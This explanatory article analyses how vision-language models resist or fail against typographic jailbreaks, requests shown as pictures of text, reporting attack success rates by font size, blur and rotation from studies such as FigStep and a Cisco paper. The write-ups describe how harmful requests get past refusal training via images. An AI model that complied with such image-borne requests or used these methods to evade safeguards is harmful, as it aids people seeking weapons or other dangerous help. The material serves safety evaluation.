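# Accidental safety in multimodal models and what better perception does to it

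## How a multimodal model reads an image and learns to refuse

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images or audio as input as well as text. One that takes images is usually called a vision-language model. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. But a user can also send the request as a picture of text, and the model then produces harmful output only if it can read the words and complies with them. Some models have produced little harmful output in tests of this kind mainly because they could not read the words. This is accidental safety, an absence of harmful output that comes from failing to perceive the request rather than refusing it, and it ends once the model can read well enough to understand the request.

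### From pixels to visual tokens

A computer stores a picture of the sentence "The library closes at six", in black letters on white, as a grid of pixels with three colour values each. If the picture is a square 896 pixels on a side, the grid has about 800,000 pixels. Most vision-language models process the grid with three components: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. Qwen3-VL, a family of freely downloadable models from Alibaba, has this design, and Qwen (2025) described it in detail.

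The encoder cuts the picture into 56 rows of 56 patches, each 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). Its layers then mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch containing half a letter also reflects the other half in the neighboring patch. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, gives the same account of encoders in general. The connector, a small neural network, then compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one and adjusts its length to suit the language model, producing visual tokens. The library picture becomes 784 visual tokens by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for reading long texts as images, and each token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The language model writes its answer from these tokens and those of the user's typed message.

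The whole system learns to read text in images, an ability often called OCR (optical character recognition), from pictures paired with their transcriptions. The language model never receives an image's text as a string of letters. Qwen first trained the connector alone, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, general visual knowledge and OCR data, and then trained all three parts together on about a trillion more. The OCR material included some 30 million collected images and about as many synthetic ones in 29 additional languages.

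Other models process the same picture differently. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, shrinks every image to 336 by 336 pixels and 576 visual tokens. This removes about six-sevenths of the library picture's pixels before the encoder starts. Anthropic's *Vision* guide says that each of Claude's visual tokens covers 28 by 28 pixels and that the system shrinks only images above a size limit, so Claude would keep all of the picture's pixels. The guide warns that shrinking can make text less legible. Legibility here means how well a given model can recover a picture's content, whether or not a person could, so it depends on both the picture and the model.

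Some models don't have all three parts. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that has no image encoder and turns each patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a vector with a single matrix multiplication. It processes sound the same way, in raw 40-millisecond slices.

### Refusal training and typed text

After its first training, on huge amounts of internet text, a language model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Refusal training comes afterwards. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a fairly small set of ideal answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the language model to give answers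 that the second model rates highly. If the ideal and preferred answers to harmful requests are refusals, the model learns to refuse but keeps the knowledge it would need to answer.

Most of this has happened on typed text, partly because of the order in which the models were built. Developers made early vision-language models by attaching an image encoder to a finished language model that had already learned to refuse. In MiniGPT-4, another open model from 2023, they trained only the connector, so all of the language model's refusal training came before it processed any visual tokens. The other reason is that human preference data with images remains scarce, as Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) pointed out in *Seeing the Threat*. They also noted that newer models do get some safety training after the parts are joined, and Google DeepMind reported minimal policy violations when it tested Gemma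 4 on both typed and image input without outside filters. Still, text makes up a large share of training in general. A third of Qwen3-VL's fine-tuning examples contain no image or video, and a later stage, in which the model learns from a stronger one, uses only text. Qwen found that this text-only stage also improved reasoning about images, but that doesn't establish whether refusals carry over as readily.

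### Jailbreaks, injections and FigStep

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker may instead be a third party who plants a command in material the model reads while working for the user, such as a web page or an invoice. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. It works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Either attack can use a typographic prompt, which is a request or command shown to the model as a picture of text.

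The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack inputs that produce the harmful or injected behaviour. Studies differ on what counts as success. Ren and colleagues complained that some count every answer that isn't a refusal, including gibberish.

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, preprint 2023, published at AAAI 2025) is the standard demonstration of the typographic jailbreak. Gong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 generate 500 questions on ten forbidden topics, reviewed them by hand and put them to six open models, once as typed text and once as pictures of text with a harmless-looking typed instruction. Typed questions succeeded 44.8% of the time on average, and pictures 82.5%. Among the three versions of MiniGPT-4 tested, the gap was widest where the model's refusals had worked on typed questions. The success rate rose from 23.8% to 82.6% for the version built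 on Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained strictly to refuse. For the version built on the laxer Vicuna-13B, it was already 83.4% with typed questions and barely changed with pictures.

In these figures, an attack counted as a success if human reviewers judged that any one of five tries produced a prohibited answer. On a subset of 50 questions, a single try succeeded for 82% of questions on LLaVA-1.5, but only about 60% on MiniGPT-4 and on CogVLM, a third open model. Three of the ten topics were legal, financial and medical advice, where many people would not want a refusal. Excluding them makes the result stronger, if anything. On the other seven topics, the success rate against the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 rose from about 5% to 77%.

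To test whether the picture or the wording made the attack succeed, Gong and colleagues typed out everything the picture and its accompanying instruction contained. Success on the 50 questions fell from 92% to 60% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 90% to 30% on MiniGPT-4, so the picture contributed a good deal, though the wording also mattered somewhat. In both models, the internal representations of harmful and innocent questions were clearly separate when the questions were typed but overlapped when they were shown as pictures. Gong and colleagues attributed this to visual input being "only semantically but not safely aligned" with text, meaning that the models can understand a harmful question in a picture without recognizing that they should refuse it. Researchers use the term mismatched generalization for the general pattern in which a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its refusal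 training does not cover.

Open models have since improved. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent ones on 472 harmful requests. Given a picture of the written request and a neutral typed question, the models refused between 61.7% and 100% of the time. When the picture showed the harmful subject without spelling it out, they refused between 10.4% and 93.4% of the time, and every model refused less often than it did with the written version. The paper's explanation is that once a model has decoded the words in a picture, those words trigger the refusals it learned from text.

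They had causal evidence that this text pathway matters. In each model they found between 48 and 130 neurons, about 0.01% of the total, that drove refusal of typed requests. Resetting these neurons to their average value on safe requests cut refusal by an average of 43 points for typed harmful requests and by 20 points when the only harmful content was in the image. They found at most nine equivalent neurons for images in any model, and these had no consistent effect. The study was limited to 472 requests that models reliably refuse when typed, and it labelled answers only as "refuse" or "comply", so a model that misread the picture could be counted as complying. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) steered models with a refusal signal extracted from text alone, which made them refuse more unsafe image inputs but also more safe ones.

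### Reading and complying as separate steps

CogVLM had the lowest score on typed questions of the six models in the FigStep study, 8.2%, but this was accidental safety. Gong and colleagues read its answers and found that it mostly had not understood the questions. It would reply that the image contained no such information when there was no image. When it was given the pictures, which it could read, its score rose to 87%.

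A simple decomposition keeps such cases apart:

P(harmful output) = P(content is read) × P(model complies, given that it was read)

A readability failure, in which an attack fails because the model could not make out the text, lowers the overall attack success rate exactly as a refusal does. The conditional attack success rate counts only inputs the model understood, and researchers have begun to measure it for real models.

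Ren and colleagues made a similar split by sorting answers into refusals, successful attacks and "instruction non-following", where the model neither refuses nor complies. Across four attack datasets, Llama 3.2 Vision gave harmful answers only 4% of the time, against 48% to 59% for the other three models. But it refused only about 20% of the time, and the remaining 76% of its answers were non-following. Ren and colleagues trace much of this to the model mistaking ordinary prompts for requests to identify a person, rather than to poor reading. Non-following is therefore only a rough guide to what a model failed to read, and asking the model directly what the picture contains is a better test.

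Even that test can mislead. The formula assumes that an unread request yields no harm, which makes LLaVA-1.5 a difficult case. Ren and colleagues found that it could not accurately transcribe the words in a FigStep picture, whereas Gong and colleagues had inferred from their own success rates that such models recognise the text accurately. Yet when Ren and colleagues matched each visual token to the nearest word in the model's vocabulary, the matches included "method", "illegal" and "organ". On the FigStep dataset the same model complied fully 48% of the time. A transcription test would have counted these pictures as unread, even though the model picked up enough of the meaning to act on it. "Read" in the formula therefore has to mean that the model recovered the request well enough to act on it, which is harder to measure than transcription.

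The assumption also fails when the typed text reveals the request, since the model can then comply without using the image. It fails again when an attacker has optimized an image's pixels to push the model towards harmful answers, because such an image need not contain a legible request.

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that attaching an image, whatever it showed, could shift refusal rates on borderline requests by 23 to 51 points. The effect was large in some models and absent in others. A compliance rate measured on typed requests is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on requests with images.

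In an invented example, Model A reads 20% of the harmful pictures in a test and complies with 60% of those it reads, so its attack success rate is 12%. Model B reads 95% and complies with 8% of those, so its rate is 7.6%. Now suppose an upgrade lets Model A also read 95%.

| Invented model | Unread | Read and refused | Read and complied (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reading 20% | 80% | 8% | 12% |
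| B, reading 95% | 5% | 87.4% | 7.6% |
| A, reading 95% | 5% | 38% | 57% |

Model A's rate rises from 12% to 57%, though its tendency to refuse has not changed. Model B already read 95% of the pictures, so its rate stays at 7.6%. A was more than seven times as likely as B to comply with a request it had read, although the original scores of 12% and 7.6% made the two models look similar. If A had read only a tenth of the pictures, it would have scored 6% and appeared safer than B.

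The 57% figure holds only if A complies with the newly legible pictures as often as with those it could already read. A real upgrade might well raise or lower its compliance rate, because the training that improves a model's reading can also change what it refuses.

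## Why small or degraded text is hard to read, and how that limit moves

In the invented upgrade, Model A went from reading 20% of the pictures to reading 95%. A real model can improve that much only if the pictures it failed on were readable, and some are not. A sender may draw a sentence with so few pixels that an "e" and a "c" become the same grey smudge. A service may shrink a sharp image to that state before the model receives it, and heavy blur has a similar effect. This is destroyed detail, meaning that the information that distinguished the letters is gone before the encoder processes the image. Missed detail is still present in the pixels, but the encoder fails to extract it.

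Accidental safety can arise when a model misses detail in an image or when shrinking the image destroys that detail. Only the protection from missed detail is sure to weaken as models improve, because a better encoder recovers more of what the pixels contain. No training can recover detail the pixels have lost, but when a service does the shrinking, the original file keeps all its detail and the provider can raise its size limit at any time. Text that the service used to destroy then reaches the encoder, and any remaining protection depends on the model failing to read it.

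Models can also read degraded text by guessing, because ordinary language is redundant and a model can fill in a smudged word from the words around it. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how much DeepSeek-OCR, an open model for transcribing dense pages, relies on such guessing. When they corrupted the wording so that context no longer helped, its accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%. Traditional OCR programs, which locate and recognize text in separate steps, were affected much less. A request in plain English is therefore easier to recover than a password, and a model may understand the request even if it couldn't identify many of its letters in isolation.

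### How small is too small

*Hawkeye* (2026) tests many models on clean, computer-generated text at smaller and smaller heights. Most of those tested through an API, and all of the Qwen3-VL models, got at least 90% of characters right down to about 5 pixels. To reach the same accuracy, GPT-4o, from 2024, needed text at least 7.2 pixels high, and GPT-5 needed 6.3. At 4 pixels, where a letter is roughly two pixels wide, GPT-6 Astra got 27% of characters right and Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, got 40%. On images from real scenes, accuracy began to fall at a mean text height of about 20 pixels, four times the limit for clean text, but those images came from a benchmark of blurry text, so size was not the only difficulty.

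Other studies put the threshold higher. In *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B's recognition of the text in its test questions rose from 49% to 86% as character height increased from 9 to 15 pixels. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) inferred a threshold of 8 to 10 pixels from the success of attacks. Both tests differ from counting correct characters on a clean chart, so a "minimum readable size" applies only to a particular model, layout and task. Size also isn't the only factor. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares how models do on typed questions and on pictures of the same questions. Very small type widened the gap for most models, but several did markedly worse with pictures even in clean, standard type.

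Models fail near these limits partly because they miss detail that is present in the image. The best evidence is that training alone can lower the limit. The two models trained in the *Hawkeye* project each scored about 7 points higher than the model it started from on eye-chart symbols up to 7 pixels tall. The images were the same, so the original models had not extracted all the information in the pixels.

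*Know When to Zoom* (2026) found that text can become harder to read even when no pixels are lost. The study placed text on canvases from 1,024 to 8,000 pixels in size and estimated the text size at which each model began to read more than half of it correctly. The service hosting Qwen passes on the three smallest canvases at full resolution, yet Qwen's threshold rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across them. The letters were equally sharp but took up a smaller part of the larger images.

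### How many letters fit in a token

The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a document-reading model that uses Qwen's image encoder, attributes the difficulty of small text to the number of visual tokens. Giving the model more tokens per page, without adding detail to the image, improved its reading, most of all on small text. Re-rendering the pages at a higher resolution, which did add detail, gained only another 0.3 points on long passages of tiny text. By this account, the model struggles with small text because each letter gets too small a share of a token, even when it has enough pixels.

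A rough estimate shows how small that share is. Suppose that letters are half as wide as the font size and that lines are 1.2 times as high. In type of *s* pixels, each character then occupies 0.5*s* × 1.2*s* = 0.6*s*² pixels. A visual token that covers 28 by 28 pixels, the size Anthropic gives for Claude, therefore contains

784 / (0.6*s*²) ≈ 1,307 / *s*² characters.

This comes to about 36 characters per token at 6 pixels, 13 at 10 pixels and 3 at 20 pixels, so halving the font size quadruples the number of characters per token. Qwen's tokens and the patches that OpenAI describes for its recent models cover 32 by 32 pixels, which raises every figure by about 30%. The estimate agrees fairly well with the *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, which covers print at 150 dots per inch. The report counts three to four characters per token for 10-point print (about 21 pixels), where the formula gives 3.9,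 and about 20 for 4-point print (about 8 pixels), where the formula gives 25.

Token capacity is a different limit from pixel legibility, which depends only on the image. A letter in 10-pixel type covers about 50 pixels, enough for a person to recognize it. But the encoder has to store the identity and order of 13 such letters in a single vector, and the language model has to recover them all from that vector. The vector has a thousand or more numbers, which is probably enough room, but how much the encoder can store and the language model can recover depends on their training.

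DeepSeek-OCR is the best-known attempt to find out how much a token can hold. Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, set out to compress long documents by turning them into pictures, on the principle that a picture of a page can cost fewer tokens than its text. Their compression ratio is the number of text tokens on the page divided by the number of visual tokens the model uses for it. They tested 100 English pages at two image sizes, 512 and 640 pixels square, which the encoder reduces to 64 and 100 visual tokens. Some of the results were:

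| Text tokens on the page | With 64 visual tokens | With 100 visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 96.5% correct at 10.5× | 98.5% correct at 6.7× |
| 900–1,000 | 85.9% at 15.1× | 96.8% at 9.7× |
| 1,000–1,100 | 79.3% at 16.5× | 91.5% at 10.6× |
| 1,200–1,300 | 59.1% at 19.7× | 87.1% at 12.6× |

Accuracy stays around 97% up to a compression ratio of ten text tokens per visual token and falls to about 60% near twenty. An English text token averages around four characters, so a ratio of ten puts about 40 characters in each visual token. Type 6 pixels high puts 36 characters in each of Claude's visual tokens, which is slightly less dense. A model built for the purpose can evidently read text this dense.

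The decline beyond ten-to-one is harder to interpret because both limits contribute to it. Wei and colleagues suggest that longer documents have more complex layouts and that their text blurs at these image sizes. The blurring is plausible, since a page of 1,250 text tokens has some 5,000 characters, which leaves about 52 pixels for each in a 512-by-512-pixel image. By the proportions used above, that is 9-pixel type at most, and smaller once the page has margins. Accuracy also depends on more than the ratio. At about 10.5 to one, the model got 96.5% right on the shorter pages and 91.5% on the longer ones. These groups contained only 7 and 11 pages, though, and the 59% figure comes from only four.

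*How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) tested the same model on increasingly long texts at four image sizes, shuffling blocks of text to limit guessing. Errors stayed near zero for short texts and became unstable as the texts grew. Eventually the model failed abruptly, at what the paper calls a "Hard Wall".

General-purpose models tolerate much less compression. Ge (2026), in *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, gave recent models long articles as images and chose the type size for each model to protect its accuracy. Keeping each model within a few points of its score on typed text limited compression to a factor of 1.13 to 1.97. Qwen3.8-27B lost 4.4 points at 1.36× and 11.8 points at 2.41×. Answering questions about an article is a harder test than copying it out, which explains some of the gap from DeepSeek-OCR's 10×. Specialized training might close part of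 the rest, but Glyph, a model trained specifically to read compressed text, still scored 11 points lower from images than from typed text at 1.79×.

When a token is overloaded, the model seems to lose exact wording before general meaning. *Visual Text Compression as Measure Transport* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) models the loss as averaging within each patch, which can give "2023" and "2024" nearly the same representation. *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with code. Showing code as images led to much better summaries than shortening it by deleting passages, but images were weaker on tasks where every symbol had to be right. Dense text is therefore a weak safeguard against harmful requests, since the model may need only the gist.

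### Larger images, zoom and training

The most visible change in 2025 and 2026 is that services shrink images less. Anthropic's 2024 documentation set the limit at 1,568 pixels on the longer side or about 1,600 visual tokens, and told users that sending larger images would cause delay "without giving you any additional model performance". Anthropic now allows 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens for Claude 4.7 and later, while older models are still limited to 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens.

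OpenAI's limits have moved further. GPT-4o receives an image that fits within 2,048 pixels square and whose shorter side is at most 768 pixels. GPT-5.4 introduced an optional "original" setting that allows up to 10,000 patches, and GPT-5.5 made it the default. GPT-6 Astra's default setting preserves an image's size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels. An image that needs more than 30,000 patches causes an error instead of being silently shrunk. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a picture 6,000 pixels square, which needs 35,344 patches. GPT-5.6 rejects it at the "original" setting but accepts it at "high" after reducing it to 2,500 patches.

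The table below shows the practical effect on a single image, a 4K screenshot (3,840 by 2,160 pixels) filled with 10-pixel type. The last column applies the estimate of characters per token.

| Model and setting | Size received (pixels) | Type size received | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, high detail | 1,365 × 768 | 3.6 px | – |
| Claude before 4.7 | 1,456 × 819 | 3.8 px | about 90 |
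| GPT-6 Astra, high detail | about 2,100 × 1,180 | 5.5 px | about 57 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 × 1,449 | 6.7 px | about 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3,840 × 2,160 | 10 px | about 17 |

(GPT-4o has no entry in the last column because OpenAI counts its image tokens by large tiles.)

The service destroys most of the detail in this text before GPT-4o receives it, whereas GPT-6 Astra receives every pixel. Combining these sizes with the *Hawkeye* thresholds gives a rough idea of where the improvement came from. The smallest type GPT-4o could read was about 7.2 pixels after shrinking, or 20 pixels in the original screenshot. If GPT-6 Astra's limit is the 5 pixels typical of current models, the smallest readable type has become four times smaller. The larger image accounts for a factor of 2.8 and better reading for a factor of 1.4. This probably overstates the gain, since Qwen's results on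 large canvases suggest that small type is harder to read in a big image even at full size. Still, for large images the provider's settings seem to have mattered more than the encoder.

Limits on image size also explain much of what *Know When to Zoom* found for Anthropic's Sonnet. The letter size Sonnet needed to read text grew from 4.2 pixels on the smallest canvas to 12.0 on the largest. When the study measured letters in the tokens the model received instead of original pixels, the largest size needed was only 25% to 40% above the smallest.

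Some providers default to smaller inputs. According to Google's *Media resolution* guide, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 use about 1,120 tokens per image by default and 2,240 at the highest setting. For the 4K screenshot, that would be about 120 characters per token by default and 60 at the highest setting. Google advises users to raise the resolution for dense documents and charts, but says quality on standard PDFs usually stops improving at 560 tokens. When users set a PDF's resolution explicitly, Gemini receives the file's own text along with the page images, so the size of the print hardly matters.

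Zooming gets around a size limit without raising it. A tool crops part of the original image and sends it as a new image, so the model can use its full token allowance on that part. An older Claude model receives the 4K screenshot's 10-pixel type at 3.8 pixels, but if a tool sends one quarter of the screen, the same type arrives at 7.6 pixels. Anthropic's tools for operating computers and browsers use this kind of zoom. Tang and colleagues tested a related method that finds the regions where encoding is likely to have lost the most information and encodes them again at higher resolution. It repaired some of the loss, though they describe the benefit as bounded. Zooming restores detail only if the original file contains it and the tool crops the right place. Even enlarging an image without adding detail can help when the number of tokens is the limit, and OpenAI recommends enlarging small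 text.

Training on dense documents directly addresses missed detail. DeepSeek-OCR's training data included 30 million PDF pages in about 100 languages and 20 million images of text in natural scenes, and reading tasks made up 70% of the data. The model can also make later models easier to train. Wei and colleagues describe it as a source of training data for them because it can process more than 200,000 pages a day on a single graphics processor.

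### Where reading still fails

Even when a model recognizes the words in a picture, it may not make full use of them. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 64% of its questions correctly from images with 15-pixel characters, although it recognized the text in 86% of them. It scored 79% when it worked from its own transcript of those images. To reach 81% from images alone, it needed 24-pixel characters and 2.6 times as many visual tokens. Larger Qwen3-VL models recognized more text but had about the same difficulty using it. Ge found something similar with Qwen3.8-27B, which could transcribe 98.7% of the words in the articles it was answering questions about. When it answered a question correctly from typed text but not from the image, it could usually transcribe the relevant sentences from the image.

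These models also complicate what "read" means in the formula, because they can transcribe text that they then use poorly. LLaVA-1.5 showed the reverse, acting on text that it could not transcribe. A model that passes a transcription test may therefore still fail to act on a long or complicated request. I expect the effect to be smaller for short requests, which need less processing.

Blur also remains a problem. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the font, size, style and colour of printed text. Gemini-3-Flash did best on clean images, with 66.7% correct. It also lost the most accuracy of the three models tested on degraded images, dropping 17.3 points under blur and 10.2 under heavy JPEG compression. Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% throughout. Zhou and colleagues conclude that stronger models depend on fine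 details of letter shapes, which blur destroys.

That may be right, but Qwen3-VL-8B also had little accuracy to lose. Colour was easy for nearly every model, even under blur, and a model that got every colour question right and guessed at everything else would score about 44%. Qwen3-VL-8B started only 7 points above that level, while Gemini-3-Flash started 23 points above it. After its 17-point loss, Gemini-3-Flash was roughly level with the weaker model. The test measures how well models recognize the look of text, and they can often read words whose font they can't name. The results are evidence that blur removes fine detail that good models use, but only weak evidence about whether models can still read a blurred sentence.

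In the same study, fine-tuning on 3,000 synthetic examples raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score from 51.1% to 60.8%, with large gains on font and size but almost none on style, such as bold or italic. Zhou and colleagues infer that the encoder already captured font and size, but the model had never learned to report them.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found that perception is still a weak point for the newest models. They gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols, as one would expect if the encoder had lost the necessary detail. Still, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of all questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also built the benchmark from questions that at least one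 of five earlier models had got wrong. Many of its visual tasks, such as counting the mugs without steam, have little to do with reading small text.

Their results on consistency bear more directly on accidental safety. The best five models averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant of a question correctly on every try, but reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough. Occasional misreading therefore gives little protection against a sender who can try again. If a model had a 30% chance of reading a picture on each independent try, it would read it at least once in five tries 83% of the time. The real figure would often be lower, because the encoder normally produces the same visual tokens from the same picture and is likely to miss the same details again.

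## Attack success at different font sizes and image qualities

If a model resists typographic prompts only because it can't read them, attacks should succeed more often as the letters get bigger, then level off once the model can read them. Three researchers at Cisco tested this in *Reading Between the Pixels*. They gave four models the same 1,000 harmful prompts as typed text, as images at twelve font sizes, and as images that were blurred, rotated or otherwise altered.

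### The prompts and the judge

The prompts come from *SALAD-Bench*, a benchmark for typed text. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) built it by combining harmful questions with known jailbreak techniques to make about 240,000 candidates, then keeping the 5,000 that most often drew unsafe answers from a range of language models. The Cisco team chose 1,000 of these that were short enough to fit on a canvas 1,024 pixels square at the largest font size. They drew each one in black sans-serif letters on white and sent it with a neutral typed instruction to follow the picture. They call this prompt injection, but it is a jailbreak because the request comes from the user.

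The four models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B. The team ran Qwen on its own machines and used the others through Microsoft Azure with the provider's guardrails switched off. The results therefore reflect the models' own refusals, and a customer with the guardrails on would probably see fewer successful attacks.

GPT-4o also judged the answers, counting one as a success if it contained any information that could help with the harmful purpose, even alongside warnings. Everything else counted as a failure, including both refusals and misreadings. This lenient standard probably inflates the absolute rates. Typed prompts succeeded 46.6% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas SALAD-Bench reported about 12% for the much older Claude 2, using a different judge and all 5,000 prompts. Comparisons within one model are more reliable because the prompts and the judge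 stay the same.

### Where success rises and where it levels off

| Attack success rate (%) | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, 6 px | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| Picture, 8 px | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| Picture, 10 px | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| Picture, 20 px | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| Typed text | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |

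Attack success rises between 6 and 10 pixels mostly because the models can read the larger letters better. The prompts, the typed instruction and the judge are the same at both sizes, and larger letters give a model no obvious new reason to comply. Above 10 pixels the rates barely change, even though letters at 28 pixels cover almost eight times the area of letters at 10 pixels. The rate at this plateau therefore reflects how often each model complies with requests it can read. Averaged over the ten sizes from 10 to 28 pixels, it is about 6% for GPT-4o, 18% for Claude, 74% for Mistral and 45% for Qwen.

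Dividing a model's average attack success rate at a small font size by its plateau gives a rough estimate of the share of prompts it read at that size. This assumes the model complies equally often with the prompts it can read, whatever their size. At 6 pixels, the estimate is about 5% for GPT-4o, 7% for Claude, 20% for Mistral and 53% for Qwen. At 8 pixels, it is a little over half for GPT-4o and Claude and about 90% for Mistral and Qwen.

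The assumption of equal compliance may well be wrong. Claude's rate was highest at 10 pixels (21.6%) and averaged 17.8% at the larger sizes, so Claude may refuse less often when text is barely legible. But the difference is small enough to be noise, because Qwen's rate differed by more between two measurements of unaltered 20-pixel pictures. The team measured these once for the font-size test and once as the baseline for the altered pictures, and Qwen's rate was 48.2% the first time and 43.4% the second.

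Shrinking probably explains some of GPT-4o's difficulty. If Azure shrinks pictures as OpenAI's own service does, type drawn at 6, 8 and 10 pixels reaches the model at 4.5, 6 and 7.5 pixels, and GPT-4o needed 7.2 pixels in *Hawkeye*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 should receive the picture at full size under Anthropic's limits, so its failures at 6 pixels need another explanation. They may occur because letters are shorter than their font size. In a typical sans-serif font, 6-pixel type has capitals just over 4 pixels tall, and most lower-case letters are about 3.

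Mistral is the clearest case of accidental safety in the study. At 6 pixels, 85% of the pictures produced no harmful output, compared with only about 26% at readable sizes, so most of its apparent safety at 6 pixels came from failing to read the text. GPT-4o complied with fewer than 8% of the pictures at any size, so much less of its safety depended on the text being unreadable. Font size also changes which model looks worst. Qwen has the highest attack success rate at 6 pixels, but at 8 pixels Mistral's is 27 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

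The paper's abstract describes attack success at 6 pixels as "near-zero". That is fair for GPT-4o and Claude, but Mistral still gave harmful answers to about one picture in seven, and Qwen to nearly one in four. A follow-up, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026), more carefully describes a reduction at 6 pixels whose size varies by model.

Two studies of planted commands also found that small text rarely works. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), success was negligible below a certain relative text size, but 214 of 800 attempts succeeded at a slightly larger size and 303 of 800 at a larger size still. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested text blended faintly into a picture. In its most restrictive setting, 10% to 13% of attacks succeeded at font size 10 and 30% to 40% at size 20. The rate fell again beyond size 30 because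 large letters are harder to blend in. The plateau in the Cisco study may therefore apply only to plain black text on white, which doesn't need to be hidden.

### Blur, rotation and contrast

The team then altered the 20-pixel pictures. The paper counts ten transformations, but one of them is the unaltered baseline. Four of the other nine (noise, lower contrast, a grey background and inverted colours) changed success by about 3 points or less in every model. The remaining five had these effects:

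| Attack success rate (%) | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| Moderate blur | 5.5 | 14.9 | 73.5 | 38.3 |
| Rotated 30° | 6.1 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| Rotated 90° | 4.8 | 9.2 | 39.9 | 18.2 |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 3.0 | 3.2 | 44.6 | 28.7 |
| Heavy blur | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |

Heavy blur reduced attack success more than any other alteration on every model except Qwen, but about a quarter of the blurred prompts still succeeded on Mistral and Qwen. Both models evidently read enough of those prompts to give answers that the judge counted as useful.

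The paper's account of rotation does not match its results. The Cisco researchers write that rotation made Mistral and Qwen much less vulnerable while GPT-4o and Claude stayed "relatively stable". But Claude's attack success rate fell from 18.0% to 8.3% at 30 degrees, a 54% drop and the largest proportional drop of the four models at that angle. The researchers may have been comparing percentage points, since Claude's rate fell by about 10 points and Mistral's by 37, but Claude's rate was only 18% to begin with. Balakrishnan and Mendapara repeat the original claim in their follow-up. In Cisco's blog post on the study, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues correctly report that a 30-degree rotation roughly halves the success rate for Claude, Mistral and Qwen and has little effect on GPT-4o.

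The blog post reports that moderate blur lowers attack success on Qwen by 10 points, but it compares the blurred pictures with the 48.2% baseline from the font-size test. The drop is only 5 points from the 43.4% baseline in the blur test itself. The two baselines differ by about the same amount, so the effect of moderate blur on Qwen is uncertain.

Rotating an image by 90 degrees loses no information, unlike heavy blur. If attack success rates fall because models read the altered text poorly, training on rotated text could remove the protection from rotation entirely, while the protection from heavy blur should last longer. But the study's results can't show whether poor reading is the cause, because its judge did not separate misreadings from refusals.

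### Embedding distance as a measure of legibility

The Cisco team also wanted a cheap way to predict which pictures would succeed, without running the attack. They used two multimodal embedding models, JinaCLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding. An embedding model of this kind turns a picture or a piece of text into a vector, and its training puts pictures close to texts with the same meaning. The team scaled the picture's vector and the vector of its source text to length one and measured the straight-line distance between them:

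d = ‖u − v‖, where u is the scaled picture vector and v is the scaled text vector.

The distance d between two vectors of length one is given by d² = 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. A distance of 0 means the picture and the text have the same representation, and about 1.41 means their vectors are at right angles, as for unrelated content. JinaCLIP's average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, which corresponds to cos θ rising from 0.20 to 0.41. Qwen3-VL-Embedding's distances were smaller at every font size, falling from 0.976 at 6 pixels to 0.739 at 26.

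For each of the four attacked models, the team then correlated the average distance at each font size with the success rate at that size. A correlation of −1 would mean that success rises in a perfectly straight line as distance falls, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The correlations ranged from −0.71 to −0.80 with JinaCLIP and from −0.81 to −0.93 with Qwen3-VL-Embedding.

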